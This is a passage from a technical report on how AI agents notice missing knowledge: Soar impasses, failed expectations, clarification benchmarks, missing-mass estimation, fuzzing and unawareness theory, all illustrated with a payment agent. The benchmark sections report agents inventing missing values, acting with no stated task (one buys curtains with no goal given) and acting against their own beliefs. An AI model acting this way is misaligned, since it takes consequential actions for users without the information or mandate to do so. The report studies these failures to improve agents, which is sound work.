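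3. It searches for an action that would settle the matter and finds one, reading the processor's documentation. It knows that the preconditions of that action hold.
4. It cannot tell in advance what the documentation will say, so it builds a plan with two branches. If the processor discards duplicates, resend the charge. If not, ask the processor whether the first charge went through, and resend only if it did not.
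5. It reads the documentation, stores the answer and follows the matching branch.

The planner finds the gap in step 2 because a lookup fails, without estimating its confidence. It runs that lookup only because the engineer who described the resend action listed the precondition. Otherwise, the planner would have sent the charge again immediately.

### Impasses and failed expectations

Soar, a general design for thinking programs, detects gaps in its knowledge when it cannot choose what to do next. It repeatedly selects an operator, which is a possible next step. According to *NL2GenSym* (2025), an impasse arises when Soar's knowledge does not single out one operator, for instance because several conflict. Soar then automatically creates a subgoal with its own workspace, called a substate, and applies the same decision procedure there. A further impasse creates a further substate, in theory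 without limit. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), the substate describes the reason for the impasse and disappears once Soar resolves it. A payment agent built this way might be unable to choose between resending a payment and waiting, and would then create a substate to work out which is safe. If it firmly but mistakenly preferred resending, it would not investigate, because no impasse would arise.

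A failed expectation can expose such mistakes. In *AQUA*, Ram (1993) described a program that reads news stories and turns whatever its existing knowledge cannot explain into questions. He called these knowledge goals, things the reader wants to learn. In one story, a teenager recruited for a suicide bombing said he spent his free time on his motorcycle and at pinball. This did not fit the stereotype of a religious fanatic, so it raised the question of why he had agreed. The story supplied the answer, which was blackmail. AQUA can also keep an unanswered question in memory and return to it when a later story supplies the information. Ram notes that the program detects an anomaly only if it asks the question that would reveal it. For example, it will miss that someone has acted against his own interests unless it asks whether he wanted the outcome.

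Cox and Ram (1999), in *Introspective multistrategy learning*, applied the idea to a program's own reasoning. Their system, Meta-AQUA, might have only one explanation for why people hit things, which is to hurt them. When it reads that Lynn hit a baseball, it predicts that she wanted to hurt the ball, and the story then contradicts this. Meta-AQUA examines a record of its reasoning to find out why it made the prediction, sets a goal such as acquiring the missing explanation, and plans a sequence of learning procedures to reach it. Cox and Ram sort the symptoms of failure by whether the program had an expectation and whether an outcome appeared. The payment examples here were written for this report.

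| Symptom | What happens | In the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The outcome conflicts with the expectation | The agent expects one charge and finds two |
| Unexpected success | Something works that the agent expected to fail | A ledger rehearsal the agent had written off succeeds |
| Impasse | The agent tries to work out an answer, cannot, and then receives it | The agent cannot tell how the processor treats duplicates until it reads the documentation |
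| Surprise | An outcome shows that the agent should have made a prediction but did not | A customer complains of a double charge the agent never considered |
| False expectation | The agent expects an event that never occurs | The agent waits for a confirmation that the processor does not send |

A program has nothing to learn from when it has neither an expectation nor an outcome. The payment agent, for example, learns nothing from its unread records while it neither predicts what they contain nor opens them.

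In the retry example, suppose the documentation says that the processor discards duplicates, but the agent sends one charge twice to the test system and finds two charges. This result contradicts the agent's expectation. The agent checks the record of its reasoning and finds that the expectation came from the documentation. It rereads the documentation and sees that the rule covers only requests with the same reference number, but its code had given each attempt a new number. In Cox and Ram's terms, the agent now has a knowledge refinement goal, since it must replace a general rule with a narrower one. It corrects the code so that a retry reuses the number, and repeats the test.

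Cox and Ram also separate facts a program lacks from facts it has but fails to retrieve. They represent a forgotten item as present in long-term memory but absent from working memory. An agent that finds such an item should improve how it files its notes, since another search would only fetch what it already has. They found that running learning procedures in an arbitrary order could make Meta-AQUA perform worse than not learning at all. For instance, a procedure that deletes weakly held memories must not run before one that would have strengthened them.

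Most of these mechanisms would not detect the yen error, because the agent has no tie to break and believes that every precondition holds. Only a failed expectation could expose the error, and only if the agent compared the amount charged with the amount the customer owed.

### Asking for what is missing

A language-model agent does not automatically stop when a tool call requires a value it lacks, because the model can always fill in something plausible. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which agents tended to invent missing values instead of asking for them. Its own tests pair requests that lack a necessary detail with variants that the agent should carry out, so an agent that always asks cannot do well.

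A model that doesn't ask for clarification may still be able to tell that a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could recognise ambiguous questions when asked to judge ambiguity, but when the task was to answer such questions, they almost always did so without asking for clarification. Claude models asked most often, on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions that came without context. Qwen2.5-14B also asked slightly more often when questions were ambiguous. Wrong guesses in a question-answering test harm nobody, which may encourage guessing, so these rates might not apply to agents whose actions can do harm.

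*ClarEval* (2026) found three main ways in which coding agents fail to resolve an unclear instruction. Some silently choose a likely meaning. For example, an agent told to "clean up" a table may assume that this means deleting every row with a missing entry. Others ask something like "Can you provide more details?", which doesn't identify the missing detail. Still others invent a condition, such as that the data is already sorted, and proceed. If the agent states the invented condition, the user can correct it. A useful question has to name the missing detail. An agent told to "handle failed payments" might ask whether it should retry payments that the bank declined or only those that timed out.

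Sometimes the user, and not the agent, has overlooked something. Kaur, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *PROPER Agents*, built a system that proposes considerations missing from a user's request, selects a fixed number of them and allows at most one clarifying question. The limit reflects a concern that also applies to an agent's own gaps, because badly timed questions can wear out the person answering them. (Whether a question is worth its cost depends on how much the answer could improve the decision.)

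### Searching before planning

An agent can also look for missing information itself, and either the model or the harness can trigger the search. The search is easier to study when the harness triggers it, because it then always happens. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) turns a written description of an environment into a symbolic world model, which lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects. A researcher agent first searches the web for details that the description leaves out. A developer agent then writes the model, and two testing agents look for faults such as missing preconditions and goals that no sequence of actions can reach.

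Working in one pass without tools on 103 planning domains, GPT-4.1-mini produced a model that a planner could read 45.5% of the time. A single agent with search and testing tools reached 79.2%, and the full team 93.1%. Preconditions remained the weakest component. Their F1 score, which penalises both omissions and wrong additions, rose from 33.9 to 60.1 and then to 63.7, while the team scored 87.2 on the basic vocabulary of the domains. The rise may partly reflect the larger number of readable models. No F1 score exceeds the percentage of readable models for the same method, which suggests that unreadable models scored zero. If so, readable models had an average precondition score of about 75 for the one-pass method, 76 for the single agent and 68 for the team. The team's extra models may have come from harder domains, so the lower average doesn't show that its preconditions got worse. But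 these averages suggest that search and testing helped more with producing a usable model than with completing its list of preconditions. A planner that relies on the model can't account for preconditions that are still missing.

### Working out what to find out

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, tried to measure how much agents lose by not identifying the right questions. In their benchmark, SciCrafter, an agent must use the electrical circuits of the game Minecraft to build a device that lights lamps in a given pattern when someone presses a button. Four lamps may need only basic wiring, but larger devices depend on rules the agent has to discover. For example, a signal dies out after 15 blocks, and a component called a repeater restores it but passes signals in only one direction and adds a delay.

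The 25 tasks covered five types at five levels of difficulty. Every model ran in the Claude Code harness, could press the button up to 50 times per task, and carried its experience from easier levels to harder ones. Zhou and colleagues ran each task eight times, then repeated the experiment with two kinds of help. First they added hints that named a subject to investigate, such as the direction of signal flow, without giving the answer. Then they added a "scientist" sub-agent, which took questions from the main agent, ran controlled experiments, repeated each one three times and recorded the results in a shared knowledge book.

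| Model | Success unaided | With hints | With hints and scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 26.0% | 52.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 51.0% | 60.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23.0% | 45.5% | 53.0% |
| Grok-4 | 22.5% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.0% | 46.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.5% | 42.5% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.0% | 29.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5% | 37.5% | 46.5% |

Hints about what to find out doubled Gemini-3-Pro's success rate, but Zhou and colleagues caution that a hint may also prompt exploration by revealing that there is something to discover. A control hint that urged the agent to experiment without naming a subject would help to separate these effects. The scientist sub-agent's contribution is also hard to isolate, because it came with a basic Minecraft wiki and a fixed format for its notes. Gemini-3-Pro reached 58.0% with free-form summaries and 64.0%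 when each entry gave a claim, the evidence, the conditions under which it holds and an example. A note about the payment processor in that format would have a place for the condition about reference numbers.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for leading models is shifting from solving problems to raising the right ones. The shift looks modest, since hints helped weak and leading models by similar amounts. They raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B, the weakest model without help, by 27 percentage points, which removed 30% of its failures. Gemini-3-Pro gained 26.5 points, which removed 36% of its failures. Even with both kinds of help, Gemini-3-Pro failed in 36% of attempts, and no model solved any task at the highest level.

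### Carrying on without a task

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for information as basic as the task itself when it is missing. They took 400 moments from the middle of recorded runs in simulations of household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and an online shop (WebShop), and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agent still saw its earlier actions, its current surroundings and the available actions, and the instructions allowed it to take an action or ask the user a question. Each model responded ten times to each moment. The table gives the percentage of responses in which the agent acted without asking for the task.

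| Model | Household chores | Science experiments | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

The situation strongly influenced whether the agent acted or asked. In household tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses when the next step was obvious, such as opening a closed safe after picking up a phone and walking over to it. When it still had to choose an object or a destination, it acted in 28.9%. It was therefore more likely to ask when it had no obvious way to continue, which resembles an impasse in Soar.

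In many responses, the model acknowledged the gap and acted anyway. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions in the shop and acknowledged in 920 of them that the task was missing or unclear. GPT-5.4, which classified the responses, labelled all 920 actions as dependent on the missing details. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated a goal, reasoned that its own earlier choice of grey curtains must reflect a goal, and bought them. GPT-5.6-Sol rarely acknowledged the gap, but the analysis it returned had a median length of 106 characters, so the lack of acknowledgement is weak evidence that it didn't notice.

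Some of these actions were defensible. Looking around a room can help with almost any chore, and an agent halfway through a job has some reason to infer that it was doing what someone wanted. Buying a product without knowing what the customer asked for is much harder to defend.

Liu and colleagues suggest that training contributes to the problem. In a recorded demonstration, the preceding steps are often enough to predict the next action, so a model can learn to do so without using the task. They trained seven open models on such demonstrations and found that attention to the task description (the weight a model's internal computation gives to those words) generally fell, while attention to the current surroundings rose. Attention is an imperfect measure of influence, but the models' behaviour also changed. After training, they were more likely, in most settings, to repeat the original action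 when the researchers substituted a task it did not suit. One version of Qwen3-8B correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

To address this, Liu and colleagues compared how hard the recorded response was for the model to predict under the right task and under a similar but wrong one. During training, they penalised the model whenever the ratio of wrong-task to right-task difficulty fell below its starting value. Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%.

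### Failing to notice and failing to act

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, offer a way to separate failures of belief from failures to act on a belief. Let *V*(*s*, *a*) be the value of action *a* in state *s*, and let E be the average over the states that the agent considers possible, weighted by its beliefs. If it chooses action *a*, its expected loss compared with an agent that knows the true state is the sum of two parts:

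*R* = max E[*V*(*s*, *a*′)] − E[*V*(*s*, *a*)]

*I* = E[max *V*(*s*, *a*′)] − max E[*V*(*s*, *a*′)]

Each maximum is over the available actions *a*′. *R* is the belief-action gap, the loss from not taking the best action given the agent's own beliefs. *I* is the loss from not knowing the state.

Suppose that resending a charge is worth 1 if the processor discards duplicates and −10 if it bills twice, while waiting is worth 0. A payment agent that is 90% sure of double billing expects −8.9 from resending. If it resends anyway, *R* is 8.9 and *I* is 0.1, so nearly all the loss comes from ignoring what it believes. An agent that wrongly gives double billing a 1% chance expects 0.89 from resending. When it resends, *R* is 0 and *I* is 0.1, but the customer still pays twice. Both quantities are calculated from the agent's own beliefs, so neither can reveal a blind spot, which someone can find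 only by comparing those beliefs with the facts.

Okcu and colleagues could make that comparison because they used a small grid world they knew everything about. The model, gpt-oss-20b, saw the whole grid and had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes on its activations estimated its beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. A separate statistical model used gpt-oss-20b's choices to infer how it valued each state. Over 3,194 decisions, *R* averaged 0.467 when gpt-oss-20b had to choose immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. On the 2,465 decisions where every probe gave the correct state both before and after reasoning, *R* fell from 0.514 to 0.288. Reasoning thus seemed to bring actions closer to beliefs, but a gap remained even when the decoded beliefs were right.

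These figures depend on a weak model of the agent's values. On states held out from its training, this model predicted only 45.2% of the actions taken after reasoning and 29.2% of the forced ones, where guessing among four directions would give 25%. Okcu and colleagues fitted it separately for the two conditions, so some of the fall in *R* may reflect a better fit. The most direct evidence that the agent failed to act on a belief is three cases in which it chose to move in a direction but, when questioned separately, correctly reported that a wall blocked the way. Since the grid hid nothing from the agent, the experiment cannot show how well it would notice missing information.

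Written reasoning strongly influenced which action the model chose. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. This always switched the model's preference when it had given the action it eventually took a probability below 0.7, and did so in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or above. A written note that the duplicate rule is unconfirmed might therefore stop the payment agent from resending a charge, but a mistaken note that the rule is settled could just as easily lead the agent to resend it.

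## Estimating how much of a domain remains unexamined

A failed lookup or a surprising result can expose a gap only where the agent is already working, so the payment agent can't use either to learn about the 199,000 records it has not opened. To decide whether to keep reading, it needs some idea of how much it has missed. If it has a list of what the domain should contain, it can compare that list with what it has examined. Otherwise, it can make an estimate from how often the same cases recur in what it has examined.

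### Coverage against a list

Suppose the card processor's documentation lists 40 currencies, and the 1,000 records the agent has read contain 31 of them. The agent has covered 78% of the list and can identify the nine missing currencies. Yen is one of them, so the agent could search for yen records and find its error. But the agent can only find a gap this way if the list includes the missing item. It could cover all 40 currencies without ever testing the case where a customer replaces a stolen card while a retry is pending, because a list of currencies has no entry for that.

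For skills, the list is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of test items. Developers often report a model's average score, which can hide weak areas. On the MATH benchmark, for example, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the items on counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds such areas by arranging a benchmark's items in a tree of capabilities, which it builds in four stages.

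1. A language model describes the skill that each item requires, leaving out the item's particular content.
2. Another model converts each description into a series of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
3. A clustering procedure divides the items into groups with similar embeddings, then divides each group again until only single items remain. At each division it tries several numbers of groups and keeps the one that separates the items best.
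4. Working up from the single items, a language model writes a description of each group that covers all the descriptions below it.

EvalTree then calculates the tested model's success rate on each branch and uses a binomial test to find branches where that rate is significantly below a threshold that the user sets. The test gives the probability that a model whose true success rate equals the threshold would do this badly or worse by chance. With a threshold of 70%, such a model would solve 20 or fewer of 40 items only 0.6% of the time, but two or fewer of four items 35% of the time. A 50% success rate on a small branch is therefore weak evidence that the model's true rate is below the threshold.

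EvalTree searches down from the root of the tree. It reports a branch if the model scores significantly below the threshold on that branch and on every sub-branch directly under it that has enough items. Otherwise it searches the sub-branches. For example, if a model does badly at algebra overall but handles basic arithmetic operations well, EvalTree looks for a narrower weakness, such as abstract algebra. It stops at branches with too few items, so it can miss a skill that the benchmark barely tests, however badly the model performs. These branches are coverage gaps in the benchmark itself, and someone has to look for them separately. EvalTree also doesn't correct for the number of statistical tests it runs, so some branches it reports in a large tree may look weak only by chance.

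To measure how many weaknesses EvalTree finds, Zeng and colleagues simulated a model with known weaknesses. For each of two benchmarks, MATH and a collection of real user conversations, they chose ten weaknesses and generated results that tended to be worse on the items involving them. They then used an F1 score to measure how well the items involving EvalTree's reported weaknesses matched the items involving the planted ones. For most report lengths, EvalTree scored higher than the best result of either of two earlier methods, TextDiff and QualEval. All the planted weaknesses were skills that a person could describe, which suits a tree built from descriptions of skills. A real model might fail whenever an item contains a long number. Those failures would be spread over many branches, so EvalTree could easily miss the pattern.

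Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the reported weaknesses were useful for training. They had a language model write new practice problems, aimed either at the weak branches or at the benchmark's subject in general, and trained models on equal amounts of each. On MATH, targeted problems improved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 2.5 times as much as generic ones. DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B also improved most with targeted problems on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science code. Both are small models from 2024 or earlier, and the test items came from the same benchmarks as the trees, so the experiment doesn't show whether targeted training helps with skills that the benchmarks omit. (How to choose among several weak areas is a further question.)

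Poor results on a branch can also reveal a fault in the test. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. EvalTree found a branch about inclusive and ethical communication on which two weak models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude-2.1. Many of the requests on that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. A developer who treated the low ranking as a weakness in GPT-4 might have trained it to comply too.

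### Having a model extend the list

A model can also propose tasks that no benchmark contains. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) sets up a loop between a "scientist" model and a "subject" model, which can be the same model. The scientist sees a random selection of tasks from an archive that starts with a few trivial ones. It then writes a new family of tasks as a program, with instructions and a way to score the answers, and discards it if it is too similar to tasks already in the archive. Otherwise, the subject attempts the tasks several times, and the archive records what the subject consistently can and cannot do.

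With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at a cost of about 10 cents each. The model solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed some much simpler tasks. For example, when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat", it did the first two but not the third. Survey respondents judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automated scoring mostly agreed with human judgements, with an F1 score of 0.86, but was somewhat too lenient. Agreement was lower on tasks that people rated very difficult, so the archive is least reliable near the limit of the subject model's ability.

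About 20% of proposals were still new at the end of the run, compared with an average of 27% over the whole run. New tasks had become only modestly less common, and Lu and colleagues accept that they had probably not uncovered all of GPT-4o's capabilities. Repeated runs ended with similar collections of tasks, which they take as a sign that the method is stable. The similarity could also mean that the scientist model, which proposes the tasks, favours the same subjects and neglects the same others every time. A scientist model newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, might explore more widely.

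### Estimating without a list

The proportion of recent proposals that are new indicates how many tasks may remain to be found, even without a complete list. The Good-Turing estimate makes this idea more precise by estimating the missing mass, which is the probability that the next case drawn is of a kind never seen before. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

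Suppose the payment agent picked its 1,000 records at random, and each record covers one payment request. The agent sorts them into kinds by currency, card type and outcome, and finds that 37 kinds occur exactly once.

1. Set aside one of the 1,000 records at random.
2. Its kind is absent from the other 999 only if that kind occurs exactly once in the whole sample.
3. Since 37 records meet this condition, the chance of setting aside one of them is 37/1,000, or 3.7%.
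4. The agent picked all the records in the same way, so the one set aside is as likely to be new to the other 999 as a freshly drawn record would be. The missing mass after 999 records is therefore about 3.7%, and reading one more record hardly changes it.

In general, the missing mass is approximately the number of kinds seen exactly once, called singletons, divided by the number of cases. The algebra confirms this. A kind with probability *p* occurs exactly once in *n* independent draws with probability *n* · *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by *n* gives

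Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

Each term is the probability that *n* − 1 draws all miss a kind and the next draw hits it, so the sum is exactly the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 draws. The argument does not depend on knowing how many kinds exist or how common they are. According to *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024), the average error from using all *n* cases is at most 2/(*n* + 1), or 0.2 percentage points here. Chance matters more, because a count of 37 typically varies by about its square root, 6, so another sample could easily have given 3.1% or 4.3%. Lee and Böhme used a search program that tailors the formula to each sample to reduce the mean squared error by about a fifth.

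By this estimate, about 7,400 of the unread records are of kinds the agent has never seen, including the 200 yen records. A random sample of 1,000 records would contain no yen payments about 37% of the time, so the agent was not especially unlucky to miss them.

The agent still has to decide when two records are of the same kind. If it sorts them by card type and outcome but ignores currency, a yen payment won't count as new. If it treats each customer as a separate kind, almost every record may count as new. An agent that lacks the concept for a distinction cannot sort by it. The estimate also assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones and in the same proportions. If the agent had read the first 1,000 records of January, the 3.7% would not apply to December's payments, or to those that arrive after the company opens a shop in Japan.

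The estimate can also miss very rare kinds entirely. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is of a rare kind and the rest are all of one common kind. About 90% of samples of 1,000 payments will contain only the common kind, which gives no singletons and an estimate of zero. The absolute error is then only 0.01 percentage points, but the relative error is 100%, which matters when a single rare failure would be a disaster. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that the relative error is guaranteed to shrink as the sample grows only under extra assumptions about how common the kinds are.

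A small missing mass may also contain most of the possible harm. Yen payments account for only 0.1 of the 3.7 percentage points, but the agent would overcharge on every one of them, whereas its code might handle most of the other unseen kinds correctly. A list has the same weakness if it counts yen and a currency that no customer uses as one entry each. The agent could weight its records by amount. If the 37 singletons accounted for 9% of the money in the sample, by the same reasoning about 9% of all the money would belong to unseen kinds, but this figure would not reveal the yen error either.

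### Testing software

Software testers often have to decide what it means when a long test has found nothing wrong. A fuzzer tests a program by generating huge numbers of inputs, often by randomly changing examples, and watching for crashes. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of insects in a rain forest. Each input is a specimen, and its species is the path it takes through the program's code, together with whether it causes a crash. Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images.

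| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Estimated total number of paths | about 6,370 | about 5,200 |

The fuzzer AFL found no crashes. A crash would have counted as a new species, so the estimated chance of a new species is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) specifies that this bound applies only while the fuzzer has exposed no error. The time since the last discovery would have misled a tester, because it was much shorter after 24 hours than earlier, even though new paths had become about nine times rarer by then.

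The number of program paths a fuzzer has yet to find is harder to estimate than the chance that its next input will take a new one. Böhme estimated the total by adding *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number of paths found, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of paths seen once and twice. After 12 hours, with 447 paths seen once and 70 seen twice, this added about 1,430. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. Compared with that total, the 12-hour estimate was much too high. The 24-hour estimate was too low, since the fuzzer later found more paths than the estimated total. The two measures can also differ widely. After 12 hours, the formula implied that 22% of the paths were still undiscovered, but the next input had less than one chance in 100,000 of taking any of them.

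AFL also breaks the assumption that future cases resemble past ones, because it generates new inputs from earlier ones that reached new parts of the program. Ten minutes into the run, a related formula predicted that the inputs would have exercised 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. In longer runs on six programs, however, Böhme found that the estimates became more accurate as testing continued. His guarantee covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate and errors that its checking tools can detect. The yen error doesn't cause a crash, so this sort of test could miss it even after running for a year.

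Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a similar method to estimate how much knowledge language models have that has not yet appeared in their answers. They asked each model thousands of times to name theorems or diseases, checked the names against databases and merged different names for the same thing. They used the items that appeared only a few times to estimate how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers. ChatGPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and ChatGPT-4o named 702, but the estimated totals were 1,064 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 1,189 for ChatGPT-4o.

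However, some of the estimates contradict each other. Mistral-7B's estimated total was 1,723 for diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 for all human diseases, although the second group includes the first. One likely reason is that the estimates extrapolate too far. Böhme notes that ecologists usually advise extrapolating to no more than twice the original sample size.

### Facts seen once in training

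Singletons also appear in an argument about why language models state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have not been trained further to act as assistants. The argument covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern.

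Some people's birthdays appear many times in the training text and others only once. By the Good-Turing argument, the share that appear once estimates how often new text from the same source would give the birthday of someone missing from the training text. A model that imitates the text faithfully will state such birthdays about as often as the new text would. The training text contains no evidence about these dates, so the model will get 364 out of 365 wrong. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

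The full result has several correction terms. With at least 99% probability, the error rate is no lower than

*s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *s* is the proportion of training examples that are singletons, *N* is the number of examples, and *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. Calibration here concerns how much probability the model gives to groups of statements compared with how often they occur in the training text. It is not about the model's forecasts of its own success. For birthdays, with *s* at 20% and *δ* at zero, 100 million examples give a minimum error rate of 18%, but a million give less than 8%. For yes-or-no questions *m* is 1, so this formula gives no useful minimum. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier version of the argument,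 show that no much higher minimum is possible. A program that memorises its training facts and invents others at the right rate is calibrated and makes errors about as often as the singleton share.

Experiments support the link with singletons. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) used facts about films to train simple models that predict each word from the previous one. As the singleton share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which under the formula can offset part of the increase in hallucination. In further experiments, including some with fine-tuned language models, they deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut hallucination by up to 40%.

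The minimum does not apply to every system that contains a language model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system is badly calibrated in their sense, because it no longer imitates the text. An agent can similarly avoid these errors by looking up obscure facts instead of recalling them, and reporting when it finds nothing.

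The original argument also assumes that every statement absent from the training text is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for science, where known patterns make some untested statements much more plausible than others. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models from two open-weight families to propose either chemical formulas with given properties or changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They varied the share of singletons in the training data and counted how many answers matched results that appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs. More singletons consistently led to more correct discoveries. But some plausible guesses are false. If a model's guesses have an average probability *γ* of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods is *γ*/(1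 − *γ*), which is one to one when *γ* is 50% and one to nine when it is 10%.

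## Gaps the agent has no concept for

A missing-mass estimate counts new kinds of case, and an agent can count only the kinds it can tell apart. Suppose that after the payment agent's model finished training, banks began to hold some charges instead of immediately approving or declining them. A hold reserves the customer's money for ten days before the bank decides. The agent's records contain 970 approvals and 30 declines, so it gives approval a probability of 97% and decline 3%.

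These probabilities add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for a hold. The agent has no entry for holds, so it has not judged them to be unlikely. It could set aside 1% for "something else", but it still wouldn't know what a hold looks like or what to do about one. This condition is called unawareness, meaning that the agent's list of relevant possibilities is incomplete. Schipper's survey of the field, *Unawareness* (2014), compares it with risk and ambiguity, where the list is complete. Under risk, the decision maker can give each possibility a probability, while under ambiguity the probabilities are hard to assign.

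Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, distinguish three senses of being aware of something: attending to it, having the concepts needed to conceive of it, and being able to process it. The payment agent's yen error was a failure of attention, since the agent knew that some currencies have no cents, but it lacks the concept of a hold. A language model can discuss almost anything that someone describes to it, so many of its apparent gaps in awareness are probably gaps in attention, which the right question would fix. It lacks concepts mainly for things that are newer than its training or that its inputs do not distinguish.

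### The unawareness theorem

Economists usually model knowledge with a set of states, each a full description of one way the world might be. An event is the set of states in which it occurs. An agent knows an event if it occurs in every state the agent considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked whether such a model can represent an agent that is unaware of something. They imposed three conditions.

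1. Plausibility. If an agent is unaware of an event, it does not know that the event has occurred, and does not know that it does not know.
2. KU introspection. An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event.
3. AU introspection. If an agent is unaware of an event, it is also unaware of being unaware of it.

They then proved that an agent cannot be unaware of anything if it meets these conditions and also knows whatever is true in every state, a property logicians call necessitation. We can follow the proof by supposing that the payment agent is unaware of holds.

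1. By AU introspection, it is unaware of its own unawareness of holds.
2. Plausibility applies to every event, including this unawareness. So the agent does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of holds.
3. By KU introspection, the agent never knows that it is unaware of holds. The statement "the agent does not know that it is unaware of holds" is therefore true in every state.
4. By necessitation, the agent knows this statement, which contradicts step 2.

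Write K(*E*) for the states in which the agent knows *E*, U(*E*) for those in which it is unaware of *E*, ¬ for "not", and Ω for the set of all states. The proof is then one line:

U(*E*) ⊆ U(U(*E*)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(*E*))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

Dropping necessitation does not solve the problem. If the agent knows whatever follows from an event it knows, then it knows nothing if it is unaware of even one event. Dekel and colleagues also tried a much weaker requirement, that an agent aware of a statement knows trivial truths about it, such as that the statement implies itself. Under this requirement, an agent unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

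A variation on a Sherlock Holmes story illustrates the difficulty. A dog barks at human intruders and a cat howls at canine ones. On a quiet night, Holmes infers that nobody came. Watson draws no conclusion from the silence, so he still considers a human intruder, a canine intruder and no intruder all possible. He seems unaware of the human intruder, because he neither knows that there is one nor knows that he doesn't know this. But in the model, he is unaware in this way only in the quiet-night state, and he is aware of that state. He would therefore be aware of his own unawareness, which AU introspection rules out.

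Dekel and colleagues trace the difficulty of modelling gaps that an agent has no concept for to using the same states to describe the possibilities as both the analyst and the agent see them. An agent that reasons with the analyst's full list of states already has every concept in it. They suggest adding subjective states, which describe the world as the agent perceives it. In these states, a statement about a concept the agent lacks is neither true nor false.

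Fritz and Lederman object that the proof applies the three conditions in every state, including states that are in the model only to describe what the agent considers possible. For example, a model of someone who doesn't know how a coin landed needs a tails state even if the coin came up heads. Similarly, step 2 above requires a state in which the agent does know that it is unaware of the event in question, and KU introspection fails in that state. They construct a three-state model that meets all the conditions in the actual state and still contains an unaware agent.

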